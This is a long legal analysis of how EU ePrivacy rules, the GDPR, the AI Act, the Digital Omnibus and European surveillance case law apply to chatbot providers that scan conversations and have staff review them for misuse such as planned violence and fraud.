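In a 2021 paper, a group of security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. That is a serious objection to scanning encrypted messages, but it does not rebut the case for matching images on a server that can already read them. Nearly 600 scientists signed a broader letter against indiscriminate scanning, which Breyer (2026) publicised on 1 December in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

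The lawyers' objection does apply to unencrypted messages. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful because companies carry it out voluntarily. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. That is a prediction, since no court has ruled on this regulation. But the interim law's recitals acknowledge that scanning interferes with the rights of all users and justify it partly as a temporary measure, a justification that would not apply to a permanent law.

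The latest leak moved the sides further apart. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude such messages. The German Bar Association fears that the change would again allow client-side scanning.

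The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December. Reuter, writing that afternoon, reported no outcome and thought a deal at the 8 December trilogue was far from certain. If the talks fail, the interim regulation still applies until April 2028.

### Other crimes, and chatbots

The exception covers only child sexual abuse. Under its recitals, this is the "sole purpose", and every other activity stays under the ordinary ePrivacy rules. A messaging company therefore cannot use the exception to search private chats for fraud, terrorism or plans to kill someone.

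The Indonesian dating scam shows how odd the result can be. OpenAI could look for the scam in the scammers' prompts. If the victims had been in the EU, the messaging service that delivered the messages could not have scanned for the scam under this exception, although it was closer to the harm.

Such a company has a few other, less convenient options. It can ask for consent, but a fraudster has little reason to give it. It can act on reports from recipients, which works for threats and scams but not when two people are planning a crime together. It can probably filter spam and malicious software to protect its own systems, as German law allows. Looking only at traffic data doesn't avoid the problem, because Article 6(1) protects that too.

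Wider scanning would need a national law under Article 15(1). That article covers national security and criminal offences in general, so a member state could in principle legislate on terrorism or fraud. The law would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the Court of Justice has set limits on general surveillance.

The interim regulation does not mention chatbots. It gives internet telephony, messaging and webmail as examples of the services it covers, and it refers to artificial intelligence only as a tool for scanning. If the German regulator is right that a chatbot is not an interpersonal service, chatbot providers do not need the exception, and the GDPR governs their monitoring. The permanent law could still affect AI companies, because it would also impose duties on hosting services. Freshfields already advises companies to assess the risks of their AI features.

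For now, chatbot providers are in roughly the same position as messaging companies before 21 December 2020. If a court or legislature reclassified them, they could keep searching for child sexual abuse under the exception, but their classifiers for violence and fraud would need a new legal basis. Even the permitted searches would have to change. They must use technology that can't deduce the substance of a conversation, and the reasoning models that OpenAI uses for monitoring very likely can. Anthropic would also have to delete the chats flagged by these searches, and their classifier scores, much sooner than it does now to meet the 12-month limit.

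## What does EU data protection law demand of classifiers and human reviewers?

A provider can probably run misuse classifiers under the GDPR, and let staff read flagged conversations, if it searches only for serious harm and tells users about the monitoring. Its legal ground would be legitimate interests. The main difficulty is that people tell chatbots about their health, sexuality, religion and politics. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and none of them clearly fits misuse detection.

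### Why the GDPR applies in any case

According to Recital 10 of the ePrivacy Directive, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, general data protection law governs everything the directive does not specifically cover. The GDPR is therefore the main limit on chatbot providers if telecommunications secrecy does not bind them, and an additional limit if it does. The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU.

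A conversation is normally personal data if it is linked to an account with an e-mail address. The people a user writes about have rights too, including the former girlfriend in the Florida case. Software that scores a message is processing personal data, even if no human sees the message and the company deletes the score a second later.

The company needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1) of the GDPR for each purpose for which it processes personal data, so a ground for answering a prompt does not automatically cover searching it.

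### Grounds that fall short

Consent must be specific and freely given, and users can withdraw it at any time. As with messaging services, the people a provider is looking for would refuse consent.

The contract ground covers what a company must do with a customer's data to deliver what the customer ordered. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a 2023 case about Facebook's use of data from other websites and apps, the Court of Justice required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Processing a prompt is indispensable to answering it, but checking it for fraud is not, even if the terms of service include a clause about monitoring.

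Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, nevertheless relied on contract as its legal ground for processing users' data, according to *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante had already objected that contract could not be a valid ground for processing children's data.

A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. An American duty to report child abuse material therefore does not count. The EU's AI Act, discussed below, is a more plausible source of such an obligation.

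The vital-interests ground allows processing needed to protect someone's life. If a reviewer finds a credible plan to kill, this ground probably covers the next steps, but it is much less likely to cover the search that found the plan. In the *Meta* case, the Court held that a commercial social network cannot justify its processing by invoking the protection of life in a purely abstract and preventive way. A classifier that checks everyone's messages in case somebody is planning a murder comes close to that description.

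The remaining alternative, a public task, needs a law that gives the company such a task, and chatbot providers generally have none.

### The legitimate-interests test

The remaining legal ground is legitimate interests. The main guidance on it is *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The EDPB regards this ground as neither a last resort nor a convenient default. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but companies and authorities widely follow them, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *GDPR* (2024).

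Mondaq's *Understanding legitimate interests under the GDPR* (2026) sets out a three-step test for relying on legitimate interests. Under this test, a provider that wants to run a classifier to look for users planning violence would have to identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not take precedence.

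Its interest in preventing that use of its model is probably legitimate. The GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, and a December 2024 EDPB opinion gives developing AI that detects fraudulent content or behaviour as another. An interest does not need to be set out in a statute, but it must not be contrary to law. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes an online marketplace for second-hand clothes that secretly made some users' posts less visible. The regulator accepted that stopping abusive users could be a legitimate interest, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since banned such hidden restrictions.

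How the provider describes its interest matters. In the *Meta* case, the Court held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting information to help the police prevent and prosecute crime, because this is unrelated to its business. A provider can therefore look for people who use its model to run a scam, but it would have a much weaker case for searching chats for confessions to old tax fraud, since the model played no part in the crime.

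The second step, necessity, depends on whether a less intrusive method would work about as well. The obvious alternative is to train the model to refuse, without keeping a record. This stops some misuse, but it doesn't warn a potential victim, and the user can rephrase the request or open a new account. Reports from other users don't help much, because nobody else is in the chat. So there is a good argument that the provider needs a classifier for violence, but it does not need one to enforce every rule in its terms. For example, it can find people using the service from an unsupported country by checking network addresses, without analysing what they wrote.

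Most of the difficulty is in the balancing, where the provider has to consider what users can reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, whether children use the service and what happens to people the software wrongly flags. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the EDPB cautions in its guidelines that some security measures involve extensive and potentially intrusive analysis of the content of communications, and that this affects the balance. Safeguards help, but the EDPB does not count those the GDPR already requires.

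Detecting planned violence probably justifies analysing everyone's private conversations, because the harm is grave, the analysis is automatic, and a message that scores low has no consequences for its writer. Rude language and minor breaches of the terms are probably not serious enough to justify it.

Human review needs its own assessment because it is more intrusive than automated classification. A reviewer can recognise a neighbour and remember what the neighbour wrote. Human review is easier to justify when a fairly reliable classifier has already narrowed the search. Reading random chats to measure how many cases the classifier misses is harder to justify because there is no reason to suspect those users, though a small sample with names removed might be acceptable.

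Users can also object under Article 21. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Google's rule that nobody can opt out of safety review is lawful only if its grounds meet this standard. They may well meet it, because an exemption for everyone who objects would be most useful to people planning harm. But Google must still consider each objector's situation rather than reject all objections in advance.

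A provider that monitors a business customer's chats for its own purposes becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. The business also needs a legal basis for passing its customers' data to the provider. Both requirements apply even if the contract calls the provider a "processor".

### Health, sex, religion and politics

Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company that processes them needs both a ground under Article 6 and one of the exceptions in Article 9(2), which do not include legitimate interests.

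The Court of Justice interprets the special categories of data in Article 9 broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to publish declarations of private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that Article 9 applied because the name can indirectly reveal the declarant's sexual orientation.

The *Meta* judgment went further. The Court held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive data. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A month of someone's conversations with a chatbot will very often contain at least one sensitive item.

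If courts apply this literally, a provider breaches Article 9 whenever it scans a chat that mentions an illness, unless an exception applies. Providers have two main arguments against this conclusion.

One argument against applying Article 9 is that a classifier for violence isn't designed to infer anything about the user's health or faith. The EDPB took a similar approach to security cameras in 2019, saying that footage of a person in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but that Article 9 applies if the operator uses the footage to deduce health information. The distinction is sensible but hard to reconcile with the Court's later statement that the company's aim is irrelevant. The argument also fails for some of the most useful classifiers. Software that looks for signs of suicide risk assesses the user's mental health, and software that looks for violent extremism may infer political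 or religious beliefs.

The other argument comes from a 2019 case about search engines, *GC and Others* (C-136/17). The Court accepted that a search engine cannot check every web page in advance and applied Article 9 within the limits of the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A chatbot provider cannot know in advance what users will type either. The EDPB discussed this reasoning in its draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, adopted on 7 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026). But according to Europrivacy's news summary (2026), the Board emphasised that there is no general exemption from Article 9 and that each case needs its own assessment. The analogy is also weaker for monitoring than for scraping, because a classifier's purpose is to examine what people wrote.

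The exceptions help only partly. Luka told the Garante that Replika users share sensitive data spontaneously and that this amounts to explicit consent. That seems wrong, because a user who tells a chatbot about their depression has chosen to discuss it with the chatbot but has not explicitly agreed to let a safety team read it.

A provider could instead ask for explicit consent to safety monitoring at sign-up and close the accounts of users who later withdraw that consent. The dispute would then be about whether users consent freely when they would otherwise lose the service. Even valid consent would cover only the user, and not, for example, a sister whose bipolar disorder the user mentions.

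Article 9 also has an exception for vital interests, but it applies only if the person whose data are processed is physically or legally unable to consent. It therefore does not cover a man planning a murder who is able to consent but refuses to. The exception for legal claims may cover keeping evidence about a banned user who threatens to sue, but not searching everyone's messages. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public does not cover private chats.

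The most suitable exception is "substantial public interest", but it requires an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people affected. In Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process special-category data, under conditions, to prevent or detect unlawful acts and to protect children and adults at risk. The EU has no general equivalent for chatbots, so a provider would have to look for one in each member state.

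The strict reading would affect more than monitoring. A chatbot that answers a question about the user's chemotherapy is also processing health data, and the company needs an Article 9 exception for that. Regulators may be reluctant to adopt an interpretation that makes ordinary chatbots illegal. But a court could treat typing a medical question as consent to an answer and still find no exception for the classifier.

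### Suspected crimes

Article 10 allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards.

It is unclear when a classifier's flag becomes data about an offence. The Court has counted information about investigations and court proceedings as such data, not only convictions. A score of 0.7 for "possible fraud" is further from that, since it is only software's private estimate. A reviewer's note that a named user is running a dating scam is much closer, so a provider would be wise to assume that Article 10 covers such notes, especially if it keeps them or shares them with other companies.

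National authorisations can be narrow. The Dutch law that implements the GDPR lets a company process such data to protect itself against offences directed at it or its staff. This would help an AI company tracking people who attack its servers, but would not obviously help with the Indonesian dating scam, where the victims were people outside the company.

### Automatic bans

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Low-impact measures, such as a warning or a refused answer, are unlikely to have such effects, but the loss of an account might. Someone who used a chatbot to plan holidays can switch to another, but a freelance programmer may lose their tools and months of stored work.

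Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in six months, or about 63,000 a day. Human reviewers can hardly have considered each one properly, so software presumably decided most of them.

Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily stop a decision from counting as automated. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit agency calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, if reviewers confirm nearly every ban that a classifier proposes, a court could treat the classifier's score as the decision. In a 2023 case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions was little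 more than symbolic.

Fully automated decisions remain possible if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the provider relies on contract or consent, it must let the user obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. An appeal would meet much of this requirement if a person read it, but not if the same classifier answered it. A decision that relies on special-category data is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law on substantial public interest.

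Users can also ask why they lost their account. In a February 2025 case about credit scoring by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the software applied to them. If the company claims trade secrets, an authority or court has to weigh the company's interests against the person's. A provider probably doesn't have to publish a threshold that would help attackers, but telling a user only that "you violated our policies" is unlikely to be enough.

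### What users must know and what reviewers may see

Articles 13 and 14 require a provider to tell people why it processes their data, on what ground, who receives the data and whether the data leave the EU. A provider that monitors chats must therefore say plainly that software analyses them and that people may read some of them. Many privacy policies do this badly. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied 11 AI providers and found that their policies were about 54% longer than those of traditional software, required college-level reading ability and remained very vague. King and colleagues found that the American policies they compared often left out essential information. This also matters for the balancing test, because a provider cannot easily argue that users expect monitoring if it mentions monitoring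 only in a long, vague document.

Data minimisation limits what reviewers may see, but it partly conflicts with accuracy, which the GDPR also requires. Reviewers need some context because a single message can mislead. For example, a line about poisoning a husband means something different in a crime novel. A reasonable compromise is to show the flagged passage first, without the user's name, and let the reviewer open more of the record only if the case still looks serious. Anthropic logs each access to retained conversations, which helps to enforce such limits.

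A provider that uses outside contractors needs a processing agreement that binds them to its instructions and to confidentiality. Disconnecting the chats from user accounts first, as Google does, reduces the risk, but the GDPR can still apply to them.

If the contractor is outside the EU, the rules on international transfers usually apply as well, even if reviewers only view the chats on screen without downloading them. Unless the European Commission has recognised the country's data protection as adequate, the company normally has to use approved contract clauses and check whether local law, including surveillance law, undermines them. The same applies if a provider's European subsidiary gives its American parent company access to the chats.

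Before it starts monitoring, the provider must carry out a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to pose a high risk. Automated analysis of millions of intimate conversations almost certainly meets that test. The assessment has to describe the monitoring, justify the need for it and explain how the provider will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the provider must consult the data protection authority before monitoring begins.

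### Does the AI Act require providers to read conversations?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce these risks, and to track, document and report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to someone's health. A provider could argue that it cannot meet these duties without looking at conversations, and that its monitoring is therefore based on a legal obligation.

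This argument probably goes too far. A legal obligation under the GDPR must rest on a law clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them, and Article 55 does not mention users' conversations. Under Article 2(7), the AI Act also leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive intact.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail, but signing it is voluntary. Its suggestions for monitoring a model after release include user feedback, reporting channels, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logs. It also lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. Companies can choose among these examples, so it would be hard to call any of them a legal duty to read chats.

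The Act has a separate duty to monitor "high-risk" systems after release, but it applies to uses such as hiring software and usually not to general chatbots. Amendments that the Council and Parliament negotiated in May 2026 changed the rules on high-risk systems, AI literacy and testing, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). None of these subjects suggests a new duty to read conversations.

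The AI Act does require a provider to report a serious incident once it learns of one, and this obligation covers the personal data needed for the report. The Act also strengthens the provider's position in the balancing test, because it makes reducing systemic risk something the legislature expects and not just a business preference.

By contrast, Article 8 of the DSA forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on intermediary services, such as internet carriers and hosts, to monitor the information they transmit or store or to look for illegal activity. This restricts governments and courts, not companies. Under Article 7, a company that searches voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection from liability just because it searched.

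The case law distinguishes general from specific searches. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled out an order requiring a social network to filter all its users' files for pirated music and films. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), it allowed an order to remove posts identical or equivalent to one a court had found defamatory. A duty to look for a known abuse image would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to look for anyone who might be planning violence.

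It is unclear whether Article 8 protects chatbot providers. They store prompts for their users, much as a host does, but their own models write the replies. If they are hosts, Article 8 is a further reason not to read a general duty of surveillance into the AI Act. If they are not, the EU or a member state could impose such a duty more easily, although the duty would still have to comply with the Charter.

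Article 8 doesn't excuse companies from the GDPR, which can require some checking. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), the Court held that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The case concerned an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services. Because the ruling was about public posts, it gives little support for checking private chats.

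### What regulators have decided

The Italian authority has been the most active, but its decisions contain little about misuse detection. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and not informing people properly (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the ruling rested almost entirely on a procedural point, so it gives providers little guidance on which legal bases are valid.

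The Replika case is more informative because the Garante suggested automated analysis of private conversations as a way to protect people. It blocked the service in Italy in February 2023, partly because Replika had no effective way of keeping children out. In June 2023 it agreed to lift the block on conditions, including a plan to exclude under-18s. The plan could include software that analysed users' language and then blocked those who appeared to be minors. Luka, Replika's developer, then introduced software that asks users to confirm their age again if they identify themselves as minors in a chat. The case doesn't prove that a classifier for violence is lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that all scanning of chats violates the GDPR.

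The Garante still fined Luka €5 million in 2025 (Garante, *AI*, 2025), partly because the company had not properly identified its legal grounds. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

In July 2026 the authority fined Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) lists breaches of the duties to inform users, protect data by default and carry out an impact assessment, among others, but no breach of Articles 6 or 9. The fine was small, but the case shows that a provider can break the law through poor documentation even if nobody disputes its legal ground for processing data.

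### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that a new Article 9(2)(k) would have added an exception for sensitive data. The Commission also wanted to clarify that a company can make an automated decision under a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help companies that ban users automatically.

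Member states initially opposed Article 88c in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council adopted a position that contains a similar provision, Article 88bis.

Companies and campaigners disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, says that the balancing test, safeguards and the right to object would remain. This narrower reading seems better, because the provision refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. But noyb plausibly argues that an express mention of AI could lead authorities to apply the test less strictly. Misuse detection would probably benefit, since a classifier is often an AI system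 itself and monitoring is arguably part of operating a chatbot.

The change would help less with the Article 9 problem. Under the Council's version, as KIberblick describes it, companies could rely on the new exception only if sensitive data ended up in training data incidentally. They could not collect such data on purpose, and would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. The exception does not fit a live chat about the user's depression, and it fits a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk even less.

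Latvia objected in March that an exception for AI alone would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). If the exception did cover monitoring, a provider might be allowed to search for threats with a language model but not with a simple keyword list, even though the list reveals less about the user.

The Council's text would change little for outside reviewers. It treats pseudonymised data as no longer personal for a third party who cannot identify the people behind the data, unless that party is processing it on another company's behalf. A contractor reading chats for a provider would therefore still be subject to the GDPR, even if it never saw an account name.

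None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. For a provider to get a clear exception for sensitive data in safety monitoring, the negotiators would have to write a different exception from the one proposed, or a member state would have to pass its own law on substantial public interest.

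## What have European courts said about surveillance of everyone's communications?

European courts treat automatic scanning of communications as an interference with privacy, even if no person looks at the results. They let states scan everyone's communications in some situations, mainly to protect national security, but require safeguards such as independent approval and human checks. Almost all of these cases concern what states do or order companies to do. The judgments therefore do not directly bind a chatbot provider that monitors voluntarily, but they will probably influence how judges interpret the GDPR.

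Most of the cases come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention, and the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the EU Court), which applies the Charter.

### Is scanning an interference if nobody looks?

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, leaked documents about mass surveillance. Campaign groups and journalists then challenged the way British agencies intercepted internet traffic in bulk. The British government accepted that this interfered with Article 8, but argued that the interference was meaningful only when the agencies selected a message to examine.

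The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), took a different view and divided bulk interception into four stages. An agency first intercepts communications and stores them temporarily. Software then searches them with "selectors", such as an e-mail address, or with more complex queries. An analyst examines the results. Finally, the agency keeps the material, uses it and perhaps shares it. Article 8 applies at every stage, but the interference grows as the process continues. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not particularly serious, while the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads the content.

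Chatbot monitoring has much the same structure. A classifier flags conversations, a reviewer reads them, and the provider may then store a record or file a police report. One difference is that the provider doesn't have to intercept anything, because the user sent it the prompt.

The EU Court reached a similar position earlier. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it held that storing people's traffic data interferes with their rights even if the data are not sensitive and nobody is inconvenienced. Its first *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2020) concerned a French law that let the authorities require telecommunications companies to automatically scan their customers' traffic and location data for links to terrorism. The Court held that this analysis was itself an interference, regardless of what happened to the data afterwards.

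Germany's constitutional court has explained the reasoning most fully, in a case about number-plate checks. Police in Bavaria used hidden devices to record passing number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. If there was no match, the system deleted the number at once. A man who often drove between his homes in Bavaria and Austria challenged the checks. The lower courts ruled that a check without a match did not affect a driver's rights, as the constitutional court itself had held in 2008.

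In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court changed its mind. It reasoned that the police deliberately check every plate, including those of innocent drivers, because they could not otherwise find the few they are looking for. In the court's view, each innocent driver may drive on only because the police files contain nothing against them. The judges split five to two on this point.

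The German court allowed for two kinds of processing that do not interfere with anyone's rights. In the first, a system picks up data for purely technical reasons and deletes it immediately, anonymously and without trace when the authorities have no interest in it. The second is processing like that of a speed camera, which measures every car but identifies only those that are speeding.

By this reasoning, a classifier that processes a prompt to find out whether the user is planning an attack is searching the user, while a model that processes the same prompt to answer it is not. A provider could try to make its classifier more like a speed camera by withholding the user's identity until the classifier flags a prompt. That would help, but the comparison is imperfect because people often name themselves and others in what they write.

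An interference may still be mild. The court found that checking a number plate within seconds and deleting it before anyone sees it makes the interference significantly less serious. It found that the secrecy of the checks and the number of people checked who had given no cause for it made the interference more serious. It also noted that number plates are visible to everyone on the road, which is not true of a conversation with a chatbot.

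The courts disagree on whether each step is a new interference. The German court treats recording a number plate and checking it as two separate interferences. The Strasbourg court treats the steps as stages of a single process, and the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) pointed out that the court no longer counts access to the data as a "separate and further interference". The practical difference may be small, because the Strasbourg court also requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage.

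### May everyone be scanned without suspicion?

In *Big Brother Watch*, the Strasbourg court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security and other essential interests against serious external threats. Requiring reasonable suspicion does not suit bulk interception, which is meant to discover unknown threats. But the court was mainly considering foreign intelligence and cross-border messages, and it did not approve searching everyone's domestic conversations for fraud.

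The EU Court has been stricter, at least about ordinary crime. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies store traffic data for six months to two years. The directive covered practically the whole population of Europe, including people with no link to any crime. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court applied the same reasoning to Swedish and British laws. To fight serious crime, states could order companies to keep data only if the order was targeted, for instance at a group of people or an area.

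The 2020 judgment added an exception for national security. A state facing a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable may order companies to keep everyone's traffic data for a limited time. On the same condition, it may also use software to analyse everyone's data, subject to review by a court or an independent body. France could therefore use its software during a terrorist threat, but not as a permanent tool against crime.

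A legal assessment from the German Bundestag (2021) sets out the argument that these limits also apply to scanning messages for child abuse material. If they do, states could not require companies to scan permanently. The argument is persuasive for compulsory scanning, because the content of a message usually reveals more than its traffic data. It is less clear for the voluntary scanning allowed by the EU's interim regulation, where the company decides whether to scan.

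Two later cases show that the Court of Justice of the European Union sometimes accepts the checking of everyone for reasons other than national security. The first, C-817/19, concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to send the booking data of all passengers on flights into or out of the EU to a national police unit. The unit checks the data against databases and profiles of suspicious behaviour. In June 2022, the Court called this a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" form of surveillance and a serious interference with rights, but it upheld the directive after interpreting it narrowly.

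Under the narrow interpretation, the police may search only for terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, even an indirect one. They may compare passengers only with databases of wanted people or objects, not with other databases held by intelligence services. For flights within the EU, a state may check all passengers only during a terrorist threat, and must otherwise choose particular routes or airports. It also may not keep everyone's data for the full five years the directive provided for.

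This is probably the most useful precedent for a provider that wants to scan all conversations for serious misuse, but it has a major weakness. When the Court upheld the system, it relied on the directive's ban on police processing data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. Nobody can strip these subjects out of chatbot conversations in advance.

The other case arose from France's campaign against illegal file-sharing. Copyright holders collected the internet addresses of people who shared films and music, and a public authority then obtained the names behind the addresses from internet companies. The full Court of Justice of the European Union, which sits only in exceptional cases, decided the case in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). The court held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* (2024) that a state may make companies keep everyone's internet addresses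 to fight crime in general, if the stored data do not allow precise conclusions about anyone's private life. The main technical condition is a "genuinely watertight separation" between the different kinds of data, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*.

Commentators read the ruling as a retreat. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes it as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group that lost the case, goes further in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), complaining that the Court has opened the way to mass surveillance of the internet for petty purposes. The ruling did lower the protection of IP addresses, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to read conversations, because a conversation is the kind of data that allows precise conclusions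 about a person's private life.

The EU Court has been firmest about the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A state therefore cannot justify such a law by showing that it is proportionate, as it could with an ordinary interference. The Strasbourg court used similar words in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), but it objected to general access "without sufficient safeguards", which leaves open whether better safeguards could have made the law acceptable.

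German constitutional law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition pursuant to the Bavarian Police Act* (2019), a summary of the number-plate order, explains that the police need sufficiently weighty grounds to check people, such as a specific danger, and may not carry out arbitrary checks at any time and place. They may check people without such grounds if the activity itself is risky, as with road traffic checks. A provider might argue that using a powerful AI model is also risky, which would be plausible for questions about dangerous pathogens but not for most of what people discuss with a chatbot.

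### What safeguards do the courts require?

The first requirement is a law that indicates with reasonable clarity when and how the authorities may intercept communications. In the 1970s the British authorities charged James Malone, an antique dealer, with handling stolen goods. The police had tapped his telephone on a minister's warrant, and an English judge found this lawful because no law prohibited it. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain because it lacked a sufficiently clear law on interception.

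For bulk interception, the court now requires "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body, which need not be a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. The authorisation must state at least the types of selector that the agency will use. Before using a selector that points to an identifiable person, the agency must justify it, record the justification and have someone else within the agency check it. Independent supervisors must be able to follow each stage, and anyone who suspects that the state has intercepted their messages must have an effective remedy.

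Britain failed on the first three points. A minister had authorised the interception, the warrants did not describe the types of selector, and nobody had to approve selectors for individuals in advance. In *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. It also refused to assume that traffic data need less protection than content, a stricter position than it had taken on telephone records in *Malone*.

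The passenger-data judgment has the most to offer anyone designing an automated system, because the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how often the software was wrong. In 2018 and 2019, when officials checked the people whom the software had identified, they found that at least five out of six were false matches. If the software flagged 600 passengers, at least 500 of them should not have been on the list. (The error rates of AI misuse classifiers are a separate matter.)

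The system had also identified some passengers who did present a risk, so the Court didn't conclude that it was useless. But the Court found that the suitability of such a system essentially depends on people checking the matches properly. An official must review each match individually and may not pass it on unless there is a reasonable suspicion. Officials need clear and objective criteria for this review, and the unit must keep records so that others can check its work. No authority may rely on the software alone for a decision that seriously affects a passenger.

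The software's criteria must cover facts that count in a passenger's favour as well as against them, and may not discriminate, even indirectly. The authorities must review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches. A passenger must be able to understand the software well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't have to reveal the exact criteria at that stage, but in court the judge must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

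The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. One reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that the system can change are not pre-determined. The other was that such systems are opaque, so a reviewer might be unable to find out why the system matched a passenger, and the passenger might be unable to challenge the match.

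A provider would probably satisfy the first requirement if it trains and tests a classifier, then leaves it unchanged until its engineers approve a new version. The opacity problem is harder to avoid, because engineers often cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular message a high score, even if the network never changes. It would answer part of the Court's concern if a reviewer reads the conversation and actually judges it independently of the score.

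In *Big Brother Watch*, the interference is most serious when an analyst reads someone's messages, whereas in the passenger case a human check protects innocent people from the software's mistakes. These positions are compatible if people review only what the software has flagged, and always do so before anyone takes serious action against the person.

The 2024 file-sharing case applied a similar idea to escalation. The French authority could send a first warning without asking a judge. But a court or independent body had to review the case before the authority linked a repeat offender's name to their files, and that review could not be fully automated. A 2025 commentary on Verfassungsblog argues that the judgment establishes a right against automated decisions that goes far beyond existing European law. This may be too optimistic, since the Court was ruling on one authority and one procedure.

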